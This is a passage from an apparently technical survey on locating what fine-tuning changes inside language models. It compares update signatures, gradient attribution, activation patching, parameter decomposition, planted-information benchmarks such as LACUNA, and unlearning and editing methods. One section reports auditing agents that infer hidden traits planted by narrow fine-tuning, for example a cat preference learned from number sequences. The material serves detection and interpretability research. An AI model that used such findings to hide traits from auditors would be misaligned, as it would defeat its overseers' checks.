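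Unlike the records in the first section, the score also distinguishes a from b in the two-weight model. With plain gradient descent in very small steps, the sum of −gw times the learning rate is half the change in the squared weight. This is 1.125 for a and 0.125 for b, so the score correctly ranks a first. The method can still miss a weight that pretraining had already set to the right value.

### Splitting a prediction by weight, step and example

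The methods so far explain changes in the loss, while *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to a model's prediction. For each training step, it averages the gradient of the output along the line between the old and new weights, then multiplies each weight's average gradient by how far the weight moved. Adding all these contributions to the untrained model's prediction gives the trained model's prediction.

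Gradient-based attribution methods also divide each weight's movement among the training examples. Each batch gradient in Adam's first moment is a sum over examples, so every example has a share of the step. AdamW's weight decay gets a separate share. The split is exact, but it treats the divisor computed from Adam's second moment as fixed, even though that also depends on the examples. It therefore doesn't show what the model would have predicted if an example had been missing.

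When Eichin and colleagues used 100 points per step, the contributions reproduced every classification in three small networks. With 10 points, the contributions reproduced only 75% of the decisions of a transformer trained on modular addition. To check the scores, the researchers kept a small image network's highest-scoring weights and set all others outside the output layer to zero. At sparsities from 70% to 99%, this gave similar accuracy to pruning weights by size and retraining the network after each round.

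That is a good result for scores that need no retraining. But the network had been trained from scratch, so the test doesn't show how pretrained weights that fine-tuning hardly changed would score. Eichin and colleagues say that ExPLAIND is "not designed to provide causal explanations."

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used the method to study how the Pythia models learn to repeat passages from their pretraining text. They split the effect of an update on the loss for a passage into three factors:

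change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the passage's gradient, update size is the length of the update, and alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the update. Update size is one of three factors, and in the 1-billion-weight model it followed similar trends for memorized and other passages. Alignment between a passage and its own update did differ. It was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages that appeared often in the training data, about 0.25 for rare memorized ones, and about 0.18 for passages the model hadn't memorized.

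Eichin and colleagues then ranked weights by their contribution to memorization and set the top-ranked ones to zero. The ranking strongly favoured the input embeddings, which had received the largest updates, and zeroing them damaged the model's general predictions as much as its memory. They concluded that the high embedding scores were an artifact of training. So a score can be biased toward weights with large updates even when it includes gradients.

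With the embeddings excluded, zeroing 0.002% of the weights removed the memorized passages almost entirely and had little effect on other text. This is good evidence that the finished model relied on those weights for the memorized text. But the experiment didn't compare them with other choices of weights from the same layers, so it doesn't show how much better the scores were than a simpler rule. The calculation also left out the first moment and used an estimate of v, because the Pythia developers didn't release their optimizer states.

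### What each score costs

Some of these scores need only saved weights, while others need many extra gradient calculations.

| Score | Needs example data after training | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Average of U | No | A running total during training |
| Weight change, \|Δ\| | No | Saving both sets of weights |
| Gradient × weight or gradient × Δ | Yes | One set of gradients on the examples |
| Integrated gradients over weights | Yes | 50 to 100 sets of gradients, and both sets of weights |
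| Synaptic Intelligence | No | A running total during training |
| Gradient × step, using a second batch | No | A running total and a second gradient at every step |
| Movement score | No | A running total during fine-tuning |
| Loss Change Allocation | No | Gradients on all the training data, at several points per step |
| ExPLAIND | Yes | Gradients at about 100 points between successive checkpoints, plus gradients for the training examples |

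The most accurate methods are hard to use on large models. Lan and colleagues needed 18 to 20 seconds of gradient calculations per training step for a network with only 273,066 weights. ExPLAIND is more practical when it uses a few checkpoints instead of every step. For EuroLLM, which has 1.7 billion weights, it used 37 checkpoints and simulated one update at each, which took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one H100 GPU. This describes the simulated updates closely but can miss changes between checkpoints.

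Computing even one set of gradients can take a long time if the dataset is large. Wan and Zhao (2026) report in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization* that the Fisher calculation for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, takes 22 hours and 23 GB of storage. They instead freeze the weights with the largest average absolute gradient on general text. Taking absolute values instead of squares doesn't reduce the number of gradients to compute. It may not change the ranking much either, since Benzing's analysis implies that the average absolute gradient is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher diagonal when noise dominates.

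Integrated gradients over weights may be the most useful of these methods for someone without the optimizer records, because they require only the weights from before and after fine-tuning and some examples of the task. A few hundred examples, each evaluated at 50 points between the two sets of weights, would take tens of thousands of gradient calculations, which is feasible for many open models. Someone with the training records could then check whether averaged U selects the same weights, and reset each selection to its values from before fine-tuning to see which reset removes more of the new behaviour.

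## How do update signatures compare with activation patching and parameter decomposition?

Unlike an update signature, activation patching tests the finished model by changing the numbers it computes on a particular input and measuring the effect on its answer. The two methods can point to different parts of the model for the same skill and both be right, because a part can become more important when training changes only the weights before it. Parameter decomposition also tests the finished model, but first splits its weight matrices into pieces that may match the model's computations better than single weights do.

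### Swapping activations between two prompts

A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses this pair of prompts to show how to find the parts of a model that recall a landmark's location. We can measure the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris" by subtracting the logit for "Paris" from the logit for "Rome", where logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The numbers below are invented.

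1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and save its activations. The preference for "Rome" is 4.
2. Run it on the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run). The preference is −3.
3. Run the Louvre prompt again, but replace the output of one layer with the output saved from the clean run. The preference rises to 2.6.
4. Divide this rise by the gap between the first two runs: (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8. The swap restored 80% of the preference.
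5. Repeat for the other layers, or for single attention heads or neurons.

The choice of prompts determines which parts the test can find. Both prompts are in English and have a location as the answer, so the parts that handle those features behave much the same in both runs, and swapping them does little. If we replaced the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the test would instead find parts that handle language. Zeroing a part is less selective because it disrupts everything the part does.

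The direction of the swap also matters. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary for it. As with weight changes, neither property implies the other. Some models also have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so breaking a head would show only about 30% of its usual contribution.

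A high score doesn't show that a part stores the fact, either. Patching a neuron near the output may restore the whole answer because its clean activation already reflects the computations of all earlier layers.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

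effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

The gradient here is the rate at which the preference changes with the activation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a part scores highly only if its activation differs across the inputs, and if the output is sensitive to that difference.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two runs. Suppose an activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and it adds to the preference only the amount by which it exceeds 1. The true effect of the swap is 2. The gradient is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the estimate is either 3 or 0, depending on which gradient is used. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced points between the runs gives 1.8. Integrated gradients correct scores over weights in the same way.

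### Which patching methods do best?

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits. A circuit is the parts of a model, and the connections between them, that perform a task. One of the benchmark's tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

Each method ranks the model's connections. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked ones, from 0.1% upwards, and gives the others their activations from a different prompt. If m is the model's preference for the right answer, then

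faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing kept) / (m with the full model − m with nothing kept)

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. The table shows the average distance from 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | Mary and John, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
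|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Mask learned by training | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching with gradients averaged over several inputs did best overall. On Qwen, exact patching did much worse than its approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it takes so long. They also suggest that, more fundamentally, exact patching tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Scores for single weights may have the same problem.

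*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from a later competition on the same benchmark. One team combined four methods and lowered the distance on Qwen's multiple-choice task to 0.04. Another dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. It reached 0.01 on Qwen's Mary-and-John task but 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice task, worse than the 0.09 from plain attribution patching. This filtering, which resembles what averaged U does for weights, evidently doesn't always help.

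To test an update signature on this benchmark, one would have to convert its weight scores into component scores, for instance by summing the scores of all the weights in a head. This would be a useful test, but a poor result wouldn't prove the signature wrong about where training changed the model.

### How both can be right

Suppose a model has two parts. The first multiplies its input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. Fine-tuning raises a from 1 to 3 and leaves b at 2, so for an input of 1 the output rises from 2 to 6. For patching, we use a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0.

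| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change, Δ | 2 | 0 |
| Activation before and after fine-tuning | 1 → 3 | 2 → 6 |
| Share of the output restored by patching | 100% | 100% |
| Output after resetting the weight | 2 | 6 |

A signature based on weight change marks only the first part, the one fine-tuning changed. Patching marks both parts because the output depends on both. The second part's activation has also tripled, although its weight did not change.

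This happens in language models too. *A balloon effect* (2026) examines Qwen and Llama models that had acquired hidden traits related to animals. The neurons that help spell an animal's name fired more after fine-tuning, and about 90% of the increase came from changes in their inputs rather than in the weights that control their firing.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a skill that improved as a side effect of training on arithmetic. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, then names the object in one of them. They used a form of patching that follows paths between heads to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model and replaced every other head's output with its average.

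| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less, so these heads clearly matter in all four models. After arithmetic training, these heads did better than the entire original model but still fell 9 to 10 points short of the full fine-tuned models. When Prakash and colleagues searched those models separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original heads. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved an existing mechanism and added to it.

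The experiment doesn't show which weights produced the improvement. Prakash and colleagues left every feed-forward (MLP) layer in place, so changed weights there could have given the 72 heads better information. When they copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the same circuit in Llama-7B, its performance improved. This confirms that the improved activations help, but it doesn't identify the weights that improved them.

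### Moving weights instead of activations

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared copying activations with copying weights, using Llama models before and after training to follow instructions. Both versions received the same prompt. One test copied a single component's activation from the trained model into the original. The other copied that component's weights, which amounts to grafting one head or neuron at a time.

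To measure the effect inside the model, they found the direction in which an instruction, such as answering only in capital letters, moved the trained model's activations at a middle or late layer. They then checked how much each copy closed the gap between the two models in that direction.

For the capital-letters instruction, activation patching mostly selected heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly selected neurons in early layers, and the two selections had little in common. Disabling the middle heads badly harmed the trained model's performance, but restoring them in the original model brought back little of the behaviour. Disabling the early neurons did more harm, and restoring them brought back much more of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce the instruction signal and the heads collect it and pass it on.

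To connect the two groups, they traced which neurons feed the 20 heads ranked highest by activation patching. In the model with 3 billion weights, these neurons overlapped by an average of 35% with those that weight patching had selected directly. This supports their account less strongly than it seems to, because both lists come from multiplying weight changes by gradients, so neurons with large weight changes are more likely to appear on both.

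A gradient estimate was needed because exact weight patching is slow. Testing every neuron in the 13-billion-weight model took about 20 days on three graphics cards, while the gradient estimate took 28 seconds. But the two methods shared only 49% of their top 1,000 neurons in that model, compared with 80% in the smallest model.

Sun and colleagues also found that weights changed more on average in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers. This agrees with weight patching at a very coarse level, but they did not test whether ranking individual neurons by weight change alone would have found the same neurons as weight patching.

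Activation changes can also mislead about which components matter for a task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to judge sentiment, answer questions and translate. They used attribution patching to find the 400 most important connections for each task, and these alone preserved at least 90% of the performance. The layers with the most important components were largely unrelated to those whose attention patterns and representations had changed most.

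One would expect this if fine-tuning reuses much of the original model. Li and colleagues looked for everything the fine-tuned model needs for a task, including parts that already worked before fine-tuning. To focus on what fine-tuning added, one would have to patch between the original and fine-tuned models, as Prakash and Sun did.

### Predicting which parts will matter

Some developers use patching to decide which weights to train. But the original model may not have the skill yet, in which case patching it can't show where the skill will be. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) combines attribution patching with a small weight update to try to predict how important each part of the model will be after training.

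They first train a copy of the model on 1% of the data, for one epoch and at 1% of the normal learning rate. If δ is the resulting weight change and E is a part's estimated effect on the answer, they calculate

E after training ≈ E now + ½[S(start) + S(start + Kδ)] × Kδ

S is the rate at which E changes as the model's weights change. K extends the trial update to the length of a full run. The right length isn't known in advance, so the result is averaged over ten values of K.

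They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, updating only the 20% of weights with the highest predicted importance. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in percent, with that of other choices.

| Weights updated | Logical reasoning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3 | 15.7 |
| Random 20% | 88.3 | 43.8 |
| Most important in the original model | 87.5 | 55.8 |
| Most important after the trial run | 92.8 | 87.2 |
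| Predicted to be most important | 98.5 | 98.8 |

Patching the original model was no better than choosing at random for logical reasoning, so the timing problem appears to be real. A tiny amount of training improved the map considerably, and extrapolating improved it further. The very low score for updating all the weights suggests that the training settings didn't suit full fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues instead used the scores to set the size of LoRA updates, the prediction did barely better on arithmetic than the trial run alone (100% versus 99.6%).

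This method estimates how the update would change each part's effect on the answer, so a large update doesn't count as proof of importance. The comparison doesn't include selecting the weights that moved furthest in the trial run, so it can't show whether the patching calculation was necessary. The tasks also had very short answers, often a single token.

Importance may shift less in broader training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares neuron rankings in two models that route each token through a few of their many sub-networks. The median correlation between rankings before and after supervised fine-tuning was 0.97 in one model and 0.85 in the other. Later training stages barely changed the rankings. A map of the original model could therefore be adequate when fine-tuning mostly refines existing skills but poor when the task is new.

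### Reading the difference between two models

An auditor may want to know what a model learned from fine-tuning without having the fine-tuning data or the optimizer records. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried to infer what the model learned from its activations. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and computed the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer. They then averaged the differences across samples for each of the first five token positions.

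To interpret these average differences, they inserted a difference into a model and listed the tokens it made more likely. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. Training on number sequences had made one model express a preference for cats. Its listed tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when asked for a joke about a barista with the difference added, it wrote about a cosy cat café.

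They then gave these results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned in training. Each model had learned false facts, bad advice, a preference for cats or a word-guessing game. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general subject and 4 or more required specific details.

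| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to the models | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The difference also affected the models' predictions. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along this direction with the original model's, its predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. In two of three models, predictions on general text got better. Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted because all the training examples shared a subject, so always favouring that subject helped during training.

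The trace depends heavily on such uniform data. Adding one ordinary document for every fine-tuning document weakened it so much that the agent no longer reached an average grade above 2. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. Although this method doesn't show which weights are responsible, an auditor can use it after narrow fine-tuning to learn what the training was about, which a map of weights can't show.

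### Splitting weights into pieces

All the weight scores so far treat each weight as a separate unit, but a model's computations may not divide that way. Consider a matrix made from two patterns:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Pattern 2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Their sum | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

If fine-tuning doubles pattern 1, all four weights rise by 1. If it doubles pattern 2 instead, two weights rise by 1 and two fall by 1. The sizes of the changes are identical, so a map of update size can't show which computation changed.

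Parameter decomposition looks for patterns like these. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece detects one direction in the matrix's input and writes one direction to its output, so it usually involves every weight in the matrix. A second network learns to predict how much the model needs each piece for each token, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

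The researchers train the pieces by weakening those that the network rates as unnecessary and penalizing any change in the model's predictions. They also penalize using many pieces at once. Some of the weakening is random, and the rest comes from a search for the most damaging combination. The search matters when two pieces cancel each other out. Removing both would do no harm, but removing only one would, so the method has to count both as necessary.

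Applying this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights yielded about 10,000 pieces in use across its 24 non-embedding matrices. On average, each token needed 205 of them. Allowing up to eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number in use, which suggests that the count reflects the model and not just the settings.

Many of the pieces had a recognizable role, such as detecting forms of "to be". Some spanned several attention heads. For example, several second-layer heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one piece sharply reduced this attention. Patching one head at a time could miss a computation spread across several.

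The decomposition is still far from exact. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. With only the pieces that had an importance above zero, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Longer searches for damaging combinations of the supposedly unnecessary pieces also increased the divergence from the original predictions, from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but the result means that some of these pieces do matter in combination.

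The parameter decomposition experiments use a small model trained from scratch, so they don't show which pieces fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning the decomposed model and measuring how strongly the weight change, or averaged U, aligns with each piece could show this. Removing the change along the highest-scoring pieces would then test whether the new skill depends on them. The answer might not be unique, because the method can use more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, in which case different sets of pieces can add up to the same change.

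### The methods side by side

The table covers the methods from this section and the earlier ones. "Both models" means the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | What it scores | What it changes in the model | Data needed | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update signature | Single weights | Nothing | Training records, or both models for weight change | Very low if the records exist | Depends on noise, rounding and the optimizer; misses old weights that the skill relies on |
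| Gradient scores over weights | Single weights or groups | Nothing | Task examples, and both models for changes | From one set of gradients to about 100 | Gradients vanish after training; weights interact |
| Zeroing, resetting or grafting weights | Chosen sets of weights | Weights | Task examples, and both models unless zeroing | One evaluation per set | Redundancy can hide a set's role; many different sets may work |
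| Learned masks | Sets of weights or connections | Weights or activations | Task examples | A separate optimization | The search may find a combination that the model doesn't normally use |
| Activation patching | Layers, heads, neurons or connections | Activations | Pairs of prompts, or one prompt and both models | One run per part and prompt | Backups hide parts; a part may only pass on earlier work |
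| Attribution patching | The same parts | Nothing | The same prompts | A few passes for all parts | Wrong when the gradient changes between runs |
| Activation differences | Directions in a layer's activations | Nothing to find them; activations to interpret them | Both models and ordinary text | Two runs per text | Fade when training data is varied; don't locate weights |
| Parameter decomposition | Pieces of weight matrices | Weights, separately for each token | General text | A long training run | Imperfect reconstruction; fails under strong searches for harmful removals |

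## When the true location is known, do localization methods find it?

Localization methods often disagree about which weights matter, and comparing them with each other can't show which one is right. So some researchers make a model store something in weights they chose beforehand, then check whether the methods identify those weights. Several methods identify the chosen neurons far more often than chance, but unlearning methods have done barely better than chance at targeting individual weights. Knowing the right location doesn't always help researchers change a model, though it may make the knowledge they remove harder to recover.

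### Why comparing two methods is circular

Suppose an update signature and a gradient-based score each mark 1,000 weights as the location of a fact, and 600 of those weights are the same. The two methods largely agree, but both could be wrong for the same reason, such as a shared bias toward small weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue that using any attribution method as the standard is circular, because it tests only agreement with that method. Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing where the model will store the information before training it on the data.

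### Writing text into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built an early test of this kind. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they randomly picked 1% or 0.1% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. They then trained only the weights connecting those neurons to their layer's output, until the model had memorized the sentence. They scored each localization method by its recall, the share of the chosen neurons it identified.

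Chang and colleagues' second benchmark uses passages that models memorized during pretraining. Nobody knows where a model stores these passages, so the researchers tested each method by deleting the neurons it identified for a given passage. If the method works well, the model should forget that passage but remember the other memorized ones.

They compared five methods:

- Hard Concrete and Slimming learn a mask over all the neurons at once, searching for a small set that can still reproduce the text. Hard Concrete also pushes each neuron's mask value towards 0 or 1.
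- Integrated gradients applies the method described earlier to the neurons' activations instead of to weights, starting from zero.
- Zero-out deletes one neuron at a time and measures how much the loss rises.
- Activations multiplies each neuron's activation by the length of its output weights.

The table shows the results for Pythia-2.8B, in percent. In the recall tests, each method could select as many neurons as Chang and colleagues had chosen. In the deletion test, each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the first. Accuracy is the share of the text's tokens that the model predicts correctly, and it was near 100% before any neurons were deleted.

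| Method | Recall, 1% of neurons chosen | Recall, 0.1% chosen | Points of accuracy lost, target text | Points lost, other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3 | 48.5 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 37.0 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-out | 10.6 | 16.5 | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Activations | 7.8 | 21.6 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

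All five methods did much better than chance, and the learned masks did best. Chang and colleagues think this is because the masks are learned over many neurons together. Zero-out tests neurons one at a time, and the results evidently don't predict the effect of deleting many at once.

Even the best methods missed about half of the chosen neurons. Some of the misses may not be errors, because the model may not have needed every neuron it was allowed to use. Chang and colleagues found higher recall when they chose fewer neurons, which fits this explanation.

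Hard Concrete also did the most damage to other memorized texts, but mainly because it erased more. When it deleted only 0.1% of the neurons, the target text lost 29.0 points and the others lost 3.7. When integrated gradients deleted 0.5%, the losses were 30.3 and 2.1. In Pythia-6.9B, the same comparison slightly favoured Hard Concrete. In GPT2-XL, the damage was often to related texts. For example, deleting the neurons for one postal address also harmed the model's memory of others. The method may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for similar texts.

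### LACUNA: planting information in single weights

Boglioni and colleagues used a much finer target, choosing individual weights instead of neurons. They used two open models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, and 1,200 invented people with details such as email addresses and driver's license numbers.

1. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. They excluded the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks.
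2. They continued pretraining on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with 3.4 billion tokens of text and questions about the people.
3. When an example concerned someone in a group, they set the gradient to zero for every weight outside that group's mask. Ordinary text could change all the weights.
4. They used some of the people to teach the model to answer questions, training only the last two blocks.
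5. They chose three groups for the model to forget and three for it to remember, keeping only people whose details the model had memorized.

They then applied three unlearning methods. AlphaEdit rewrites feed-forward matrices in a few early and middle layers, chosen following earlier causal tracing work. MemFlex uses gradients to select parts of the model where the information to forget and the information to keep differ. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, without first locating anything. For comparison, OracleGrad receives the true location and changes only the 15% of eligible weights assigned to the three groups to forget.

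To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how unlearning had changed it. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the true location scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several scores and reported the best result for each method. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model, and its middle columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicted correctly.

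| Method | People to forget (lower is better) | People to remember (higher is better) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

Across both models and all four kinds of detail, the three ordinary methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516. OracleGrad changed only weights in the true location, but it scored 0.910 to 0.915 rather than 1. This would happen if about 17% of those weights had stayed exactly the same, perhaps because of rounding.

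SimNPO's small advantage over chance seems to have come from finding planted weights in general. When Boglioni and colleagues counted all six groups' weights as correct, SimNPO scored 0.519 for email addresses in the 1B model. Its precision for the groups to forget was 0.515, close to the value of about 0.516 expected if its changes didn't distinguish those groups from the groups to remember.

The test also puts AlphaEdit and MemFlex at a disadvantage. Because the planted weights were scattered at random, every large matrix should contain about the same share of them, so a method can't improve its score by choosing the right matrices. It would have to pick out individual weights within each matrix. Boglioni and colleagues found that precision was no better within the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can change. The result shows that these methods don't target individual weights, but they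 could still find the right layers for knowledge that a model stores less randomly.

### Did better location give better unlearning?

OracleGrad gave the best overall results for email addresses in the 1B model, and its advantage over SimNPO was clearer in the 7B model. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

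However, methods could suppress an answer without locating it precisely. For phone numbers in the 7B model, SimNPO left 1.1% of the tokens correct, compared with 11.0% for OracleGrad. In the 1B model, MemFlex removed birth cities completely, even though its precision was no better than chance.

Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether further fine-tuning would bring back the forgotten details. They fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about other people, then asked 200 times about each of 100 people whose details the models were meant to forget. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. But SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad on phone and license numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model.

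Boglioni and colleagues take these results as support for precise unlearning. However, OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its training objective as well as in which weights it updates. As with TRACE, much of the benefit might also come from freezing most of the model, and they don't report a version that updates a random 15% of the weights.

### Adding an update signature to the test

The simplest LACUNA score is the size of the change that unlearning made to each weight, which is itself an update signature of the unlearning run. SimNPO doesn't choose a location first, so its low precision is evidence that the largest updates in such a run barely indicate where the information was. None of the scores use v or U, and the weight changes from the original planting are used only in scores that check whether unlearning reversed them.

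A test using v and U saved while planting the information would be too easy. Chang and colleagues' benchmark freezes all the other weights, so ranking neurons by weight change would find every chosen neuron. In LACUNA, training on ordinary text changes the other weights too, but they never receive a gradient from the invented people's details. A signature could therefore detect the masking rather than the stored information.

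A fairer test would start from the finished LACUNA model and briefly train it on one group's details with all the weights free to change. It would then check whether U, v and the weight change from this training rank that group's planted weights above those of the other five groups. The test would compare only planted weights because all six groups went through the same kind of masking. Using details that the model has only partly memorized would also help, since its gradients on fully memorized ones would be close to zero.

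### Does a model store planted information in the usual way?

A model may store information differently when researchers restrict which weights can hold it. Boglioni and colleagues found that neither model could reliably memorize the details when training was limited to a mask containing 1% or 2% of the weights. With 5%, the models still memorized less than they did without a mask, which suggests that ordinary training uses more of the model.

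The kind of text also affects how well localization works. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained models on children's stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times. They left the repeated stories unchanged in one version and attached random strings of tokens to them in another. Deleting the neurons marked by integrated gradients worked well on the random strings but less well on the ordinary stories. With a pruning method, removing the ordinary stories damaged the rest of the model more than removing the random strings did.

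Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model memorizes natural text partly with the same features it uses for language in general. They prove that gradient descent is biased toward this kind of solution in a simplified linear network. The license numbers in LACUNA are probably more like random strings than stories, so a method that finds the weights storing them may still fail on natural text.

Forcing a model to store information in a fixed set of neurons can also change how the rest of the model works. When Ghosal and colleagues trained certain neurons only on repeated text and the rest only on other text, the model became worse at predicting new stories. Deleting the neurons trained on repeated text made it worse still, and the effect of deletion grew during training because the other neurons had adapted to their presence.

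LACUNA makes this separation less strict by letting ordinary text update every weight. Its models did about as well as the originals on general benchmarks. A classifier meant to detect a shift in the planted weights' values scored 0.485, little better than guessing (0.438). These checks suggest that planting didn't distort the models much, but they don't show that models naturally store information this way.

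Chang and colleagues answer this objection better, because they also tested the same methods on text that models had memorized normally. The two learned masks did best on both benchmarks, which makes it less likely that success depends on artificial storage. The other three methods ranked less consistently. LACUNA has no comparable test on naturally learned information.

Developers could also avoid the search by planting a capability in a known part of the model during training, so that they can delete it later. *Gradient Routing* (2024), whose masking idea LACUNA adopts, does this. It reports that, in a model with 28 million weights, combining this approach with an existing unlearning method made forgotten material harder to relearn than either method did alone.

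Ghosal and colleagues gave each repeated text its own set of neurons and trained shared neurons on all the text. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, deleting the separate neurons removed more than half of the advantage that repeated stories had over new ones. The models performed as well on new text as models trained the ordinary way.

### Does the right location help with editing?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps in deciding where to change it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of the prompt and restores activations at one point at a time.

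They then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, such as placing a Madrid university in Sweden. They repeated the edit at different layers and measured how much it raised the probability of the false answer. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

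The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. But ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain.

In their other experiments, Hase and colleagues used four editing methods to erase a fact, strengthen it and make two other kinds of edit. These experiments are more informative because the layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, which left more room for tracing to help. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

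They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Causal tracing could still give the right location, because it measures which activations carry the fact, and the best place to insert a new answer may be somewhere else.

### Does it help with unlearning?

Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that a better localization method would help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by planting the information themselves. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B, with questions about invented authors.

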